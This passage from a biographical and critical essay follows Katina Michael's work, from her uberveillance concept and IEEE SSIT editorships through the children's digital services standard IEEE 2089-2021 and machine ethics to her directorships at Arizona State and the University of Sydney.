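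Clarke offers a better reply in the 2013 interview, which appeared in the Michaels' edited volume *Uberveillance and the Social Implications of Microchip Implants*. He expects control to matter more than convenience. Authorities first put electronic anklets on prisoners, then on parolees and people on bail, and he thinks moving from the ankle into the body would be "straightforward". Officials could justify chips for old people or those with mental disabilities in the same way. On this view, counting Swedish volunteers is the wrong measure, because the concern is with people who can't easily refuse. But Clarke's claim that there were "virtually no legal controls" on implants was too strong, since Wisconsin and California had banned compulsory implants several years earlier. Those bans suggest that legislators took the danger seriously and that moving from anklets to implants would be harder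 than he thought.

He is uneasy about the religious side of the concept. He dislikes the symbolism of "666", the number of the beast in Revelation, and doubts that it persuades anyone who isn't already convinced, although he accepts that it expresses a common revulsion at intrusions into the body. His own language can be just as heated, and in the same interview he describes implants as part of "21st century slavery". In 1992–93 he had to fight to keep a passage predicting calls to put chips in humans, which an editor thought alarmist and technically unrealistic, but Warwick received an implant in 1998. The passage also suggested placing chips beside the heart or inside the gums so that unwilling people couldn't remove them, which has not become a practice.

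The criticism that the word is too broad is harder to answer. In the dictionary's sense, uberveillance is clearly different from dataveillance, but almost nobody is subject to it. In the wider sense, it affects anyone with a phone but overlaps heavily with dataveillance, which already included combining personal data from several sources. The Michaels say dataveillance made uberveillance possible and will continue to supply it with data. Their term adds the continuous record of a person's movements and the attempt to infer motives from it. This idea is narrower than the dictionary's or Clarke's, and probably the most useful, because it describes something companies and police can already do.

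In 2009 the Michaels justified a new word partly on the ground that dataveillance was almost twenty years old and technology had moved on. In January 2026, when their own term was also almost twenty years old, they published a ten-page retrospective, *Uberveillance Almost Twenty Years On*, in *Computer*, a magazine of the IEEE Computer Society (Michael and Michael, 2026).

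## Arizona State, the IEEE and public interest technology

The IEEE, the world's largest professional association for engineers, publishes *Computer* and many other magazines. Michael has done most of her IEEE work in one of its smaller member societies, the Society on Social Implications of Technology (SSIT). According to *Celebrating the First Four Years of IEEE TTS* (2023), an editorial in SSIT's research journal, the society's founders were engineers who wanted ethics to be part of their profession and were criticized for it. SSIT celebrated its fiftieth anniversary in 2022. It sponsors an annual symposium and has published *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* since 1982.

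### The magazine and the symposia

Michael edited the magazine until 2017. Her CV gives 2012 as her first year, but her biography on SSIT's website, Technology and Society, gives 2011. The earlier date may include the handover or an issue on emerging technologies that she guest-edited with M.G. Michael that year.

The couple had also guest-edited a 2010 issue on uberveillance, which included their own article *Toward a state of Überveillance*. Guest editors often publish in their own issues, but the magazine's coverage of uberveillance is still weak evidence that other engineers had taken up the idea.

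Michael chaired SSIT's annual symposium three times, at Wollongong in 2010, the University of Toronto in 2013 and Arizona State in 2020. The Wollongong meeting covered emerging technologies in general, and the Toronto meeting covered wearable computers in everyday life. In 2017 SSIT gave her its Brian M. O'Connell Distinguished Service Award.

### IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society

SSIT didn't have a research journal, which the IEEE usually calls a "Transactions". John Impagliazzo, the society's vice president of publications, had wanted one since 2014, and other board members agreed that the society was failing in its mission without a journal. But a journal was a serious expense for a small society and needed people to run it. In 2016 Impagliazzo asked Michael, who was still editing the magazine, to lead the writing of a full proposal.

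The proposal went to the IEEE committee that oversees periodicals and had to pass five stages. In 2018 SSIT commissioned a market survey of IEEE readers to measure demand, as the IEEE requires for any new periodical. The society announced *IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society*, with Michael as editor-in-chief, in *SSIT Launches New Publication* (2019). The first issue came out in March 2020.

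By the end of 2023 the journal had published 112 articles in 16 issues, and its annual page budget had grown from 192 to 352. The IEEE's index lists "AI" as a term in 36 articles, nearly a third, and "privacy" in 11. The editorial also reports that readership grew quickly from 2022. These figures come from the journal itself and measure its size better than its influence. Stronger evidence of influence came in November 2025, when Michael announced that Scopus, Elsevier's index of research literature, would give the journal a citation score covering every volume since 2020, as IEEE SSIT's *IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society* (2025) reports.

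By 2023, submissions had risen enough for SSIT's board to approve a second editor-in-chief. IEEE SSIT chose Roba Abbas of Wollongong, whose thesis had grown out of Michael's location-services project, and she started on 9 May. Michael's second three-year term ended in 2025. George Roussos and Jordan Richard Schoenherr succeed her from January 2026, according to IEEE SSIT's *New EIC/Co-EIC of IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society Appointed* (2025). Michael had edited a special issue on RFID with Roussos in 2010, and Schoenherr was one of the journal's associate editors. The field is small, and the same people often write, edit and review together. This made it easier to start a journal, but it also makes outside scrutiny more important.

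### The move to Arizona State

Michael moved to Arizona State University in August 2018. Two schools shared her appointment: the computing school, since renamed the School of Computing and Augmented Intelligence, and the School for the Future of Innovation in Society. She kept a professorial affiliation at Wollongong until 2020.

In ASU News' *New faculty broadening range of expertise and experience at ASU*, Michael joked that she was always meant to be there because she grew up in Tempe, New South Wales, and the university's main campus is in Tempe, Arizona. She said she came for "the people here" and that it would have taken something special to get her to leave Wollongong. A year later she gave Times Higher Education another reason: engineering design needs the humanities and social sciences and shouldn't be left to engineers. The joint appointment suited that view. In the same interview,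 she said that when she taught machine learning, she spent a couple of weeks on ethics or set an assignment with an ethics component.

Soon after the move, The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public, described her as director of the Centre for Engineering, Policy and Society. Her university profile listed the centre as "forthcoming", with a core team of seven colleagues. Later biographies, including the Social Cyber Institute's *Professor Katina Michael*, name her as director of the Society Policy Engineering Collective instead. Given the similar names, the two were probably the same venture, but it is unclear whether the centre ever opened under its first name.

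Her research grants, from national funders in the United States, Canada and Australia, included funding for work on the design and manufacture of biomedical implants. This was consistent with her earlier acceptance of therapeutic implants, but it aligned her with the people building the devices.

### Public interest technology

The university announced an online master's degree in public interest technology in June 2020, and teaching began that August. Michael directed the program and was its founding chair. Dave Guston, the founding director of her school, describes public interest technology in ASU News' *Creating technology leaders to serve the public* as a movement led by philanthropies such as the Ford Foundation and a network of about three dozen universities. Arizona State was a charter member of the network. Students would examine why existing systems had succeeded or failed, assess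 new technologies and learn how to involve the public in decisions about them.

Public interest technology means designing and governing technology for the common good, with the affected public taking part. It differs from regulation and corporate ethics codes mainly in who makes the decisions and when. For a tracking device worn by people with dementia who wander, a regulator might require consent before anyone collects the wearer's location, and could fine a company that broke the rule. The company might also adopt an ethics code promising not to sell the records, but it could later rewrite the code. In a public interest project, the designers would ask people with dementia, their families and care workers whether a tracker was the right answer before developing one. If it was, they would decide together who should receive an alert and when the device should be off.

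Such a project relies on the socio-technical approach that Michael and her students had used at Wollongong. A tracker that works perfectly may still not help its user if no one is on duty to answer the alert, and engineers who test only the device won't discover this. But the approach is a way of analysing a system, so a company that only wanted to sell more trackers could use it too. Public interest technology adds a purpose, which Michael expressed in the university's announcement: "Technologies are supposed to liberate users, not enslave them."

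It is less clear what to do when members of the public disagree. In the stories that Michael wrote with Laura Perusco, Colin's wife wants him to wear a tracking watch and Colin doesn't. Both are affected, and both could help design the watch. Their participation would usefully reveal the conflict before the watch went on sale, but someone would still have to decide whose interest came first. This is one reason public interest technology can't replace law. Michael doesn't suggest that it should, and her current biography still calls for "regulation that is enforceable".

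### A standard for children's digital services

The best example from her own work is IEEE 2089-2021, a technical standard for digital services that children use, many of which weren't designed for them. Michael says on the SSIT website that companies let users of any age download their apps and rely on company policies as rough guidelines.

Suppose a firm makes a chat app for adults and finds that twelve-year-olds use it. Under the standard, the firm first has to recognise that some of its users are children, and that children differ from one another. It then keeps a register of risks, which might include location sharing that is on by default, endless scrolling and prompts to buy things. The firm removes intolerable harms during design and keeps track of hazards that appear later. It also presents information in a way that suits the child's age, offers fair terms, and puts the child's interests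 ahead of its revenue when the two conflict.

Michael chaired the standard's working group, according to the IEEE (2021) record. The group began after the IEEE approved the project on 13 June 2019 and finished when the standard was published on 30 November 2021. It turned existing principles into a design process. Those principles came from the 5Rights Foundation, a British children's charity chaired by Baroness Kidron, and from the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child. The sponsor was the IEEE Consumer Technology Society, not SSIT.

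In IEEE's press release (2021), she called the standard "technology in the public interest" and praised the range of people involved. The release describes the working group as experts from fields such as education, software engineering, law enforcement and social policy, and doesn't mention any children or parents among them. The 5Rights Foundation may have consulted children earlier, but if public interest technology requires the affected public to take part, a list of experts isn't enough to show that this standard qualifies.

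Companies can ignore the standard because it only recommends processes. In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *No more excuses* (2022), its supporters could only "urge all companies to adopt" it. The standard was made free of charge, as the 5Rights Foundation's *5Rights and IEEE launch new standard for designing digital services* (2021) announced, which removed one excuse for not using it, but adoption remained voluntary. The companies that would lose the most revenue by putting children first are also the least likely to adopt it.

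Michael calls a standard "soft law" that supplements treaties and statutes. She also thinks standards can have the quickest effect on the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than the law. She is right about the first point, because legislators can require companies to protect children without specifying every step, and a standard gives companies a method and regulators something to check them against. As a step in this direction, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published a version adapted to EU policies and regulations, according to IEEE. Michael worked on that document too.

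The claim about speed is weaker. The standard took nearly two and a half years from approval to publication, which is quick for a treaty but slow for an app, and speed matters little if companies don't adopt the result. Michael had been harsher about voluntary codes in her 2013 paper with Clarke, but they accepted that such codes could support a law, so her two positions are consistent. They judged the biometrics code by how many organisations had signed up. The standard needs the same test, along with a check of what the organisations that adopted it changed.

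### Machine ethics and the control of behaviour

Michael's work on AI covers machines that influence people and machines that make moral choices. She was bluntest about the first in the 2019 interview. Asked whether AI would destroy humanity, she said she was "rather circumspect" about some predictions, then described a ride she had taken that morning with Lyft, the American taxi app. She had asked the driver to go straight and turn left, but the app kept directing him another way. She said apps already lead people to walk less and eat worse. She concluded that AI was "already controlling us" and that there was no need to wait ten years for it to happen.

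The Lyft story is a good example of automated advice competing with a person's judgement, but "control" is too strong a word for it. Michael herself said that people are "not powerless" against such technology, and a driver can ignore a navigation app. Whether he feels free to do so depends largely on how the company treats drivers who leave the route. Her remark about diet and walking describes a measurable effect, but she gave no measurements. Her warning is more convincing as a claim about habits, since people who always accept a suggestion may stop noticing that they had a choice.

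The second strand appears in a special issue of *Proceedings of the IEEE* that she edited with the roboticist Alan Winfield, Jeremy Pitt and Vanessa Evers. Their editorial, *Machine ethics* (Winfield, Michael and colleagues, 2019), distinguishes machine ethics from the larger field of AI ethics. AI ethics is about how the people who build and use AI should behave, while machine ethics is about whether a machine can itself behave ethically and how to build one that does.

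The editorial uses four categories from the philosopher James Moor. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, such as a program that recommends prison sentences. An implicit ethical agent is designed to avoid unethical outcomes. An explicit ethical agent can reason about ethics, and a full ethical agent can also justify its moral judgements. The editors knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all in laboratories. One robot listened to a conversation between a patient and a healthcare adviser, and could warn the adviser that the patient had previously reacted to a medicine.

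Some critics said that such robots were merely safer machines. Winfield and colleagues reply with the example of a passer-by who stops a distracted child from walking into a hole. The act keeps the child safe, but it is also moral because the passer-by foresaw the harm and meant to prevent it. They accept that robots have no intentions and argue that an ethical robot embodies its designers' good intentions. This argument is too broad, since a fence around the hole also embodies good intentions and nobody would call it ethical. The reply would work better if it relied on the robot's ability to predict harm and choose an action, which a fence lacks.

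The proposals for governance are the most useful part of the editorial. Developers should first assess a system's ethical risks and then redesign it to reduce them. The system should log its inputs and decisions, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can find out why something went wrong. For machines that reason about ethics, a panel of users, ethicists, lawyers and representatives of civil society would also examine the rules or training cases, and people would review every ethical decision the machine made during a probationary period.

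The editors weren't sure that anyone should build such machines, which might fail, push aside other value systems or weaken people's moral judgement. They also thought the extra safeguards were less urgent, because in 2019 they knew of no explicitly ethical machine in real use. Chatbots that discuss moral questions in ordinary language have since become common, so those safeguards now look more urgent than the editors expected. But it would be very hard to review every decision made by a system with millions of users.

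Two papers in the issue relate directly to Michael's other work. She co-wrote one, with Abbas and others, on designing a swallowable capsule that diagnoses illness and delivers drugs. Its method involves other people in the design to reduce the risk to patients, much as advocates of public interest technology recommend. For the other, Sarah Spiekermann and colleagues surveyed 124 engineers about privacy and security. Many considered these important but didn't enjoy working on them and struggled with the organisations that employed them. That is a problem for a master's degree that aims to change technology by training individuals, because graduates with the right values may still lack the power to act on them. Michael had noticed something similar, telling Times Higher Education that her students who joined large companies often left within about two years.

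Her views in 2026 are more measured. In one of three abstracts that Technology and Society published that May, she describes AI as paradoxical because the same systems can serve the public good and cause harm. She stresses the data they draw on, whether an organisation's own records or information gathered from the internet and the dark web. For example, a system that combined public posts with location data to find people stranded by a flood could also find people at a protest. This is an ordinary dual-use problem more than a paradox, but it conflicts with her hope in 2019 for technologies that "cannot be misused" or could be misused only slightly. If the flood system's value and danger come from the same capability, better design can't remove the danger entirely, and much of the system's safety depends on who may use it and who checks them.

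Another abstract, addressed to medical technology start-ups, argues that companies which consider ethics, law and social effects from the outset will earn trust faster and have less trouble with regulators. This is a sensible way to persuade founders and investors, and it may often be true. But it does not help when the ethical choice loses money, which is the situation the children's standard was meant to address.

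### The Sydney Business School

The Social Cyber Institute lists Michael's Arizona State post as running from 2018 to 2024, though her Arizona State profile still lists her as a professor. It is unclear whether she held another full-time post before she joined the University of Sydney Business School.

Her starting date at Sydney is also uncertain, but was probably between September 2025 and May 2026. Guy Ford was the programme director when the University of Sydney (2025) announced its online MBA in technology and digital strategy on 12 May 2025. The university was advertising for a director by the end of July, with applications closing on 4 September, according to a copy of the advertisement in Y-Axis' *Program Director, MBA (Technology and Digital Strategy) at University of Sydney* (2025). The job was half-time for five years, combined with a half-time academic post that would then become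 full-time. Michael had the title of director by 10 May 2026, and the University of Sydney's *MBA (Technology and Digital Strategy) Webinar* confirms that she held it in August. Her biographies call her the "inaugural" director, which presumably means the first to run the degree with students, since the first intake was due in early 2026.

The curriculum includes a unit on AI and digital ethics, but the university had announced it before she arrived. Her biography now describes public interest technology as a new business model, based on "principled innovation" rather than economics alone. In Arizona it was a movement with philanthropic backing. A business also needs customers or investors who will pay for the principles, and her MBA students will have to identify them.
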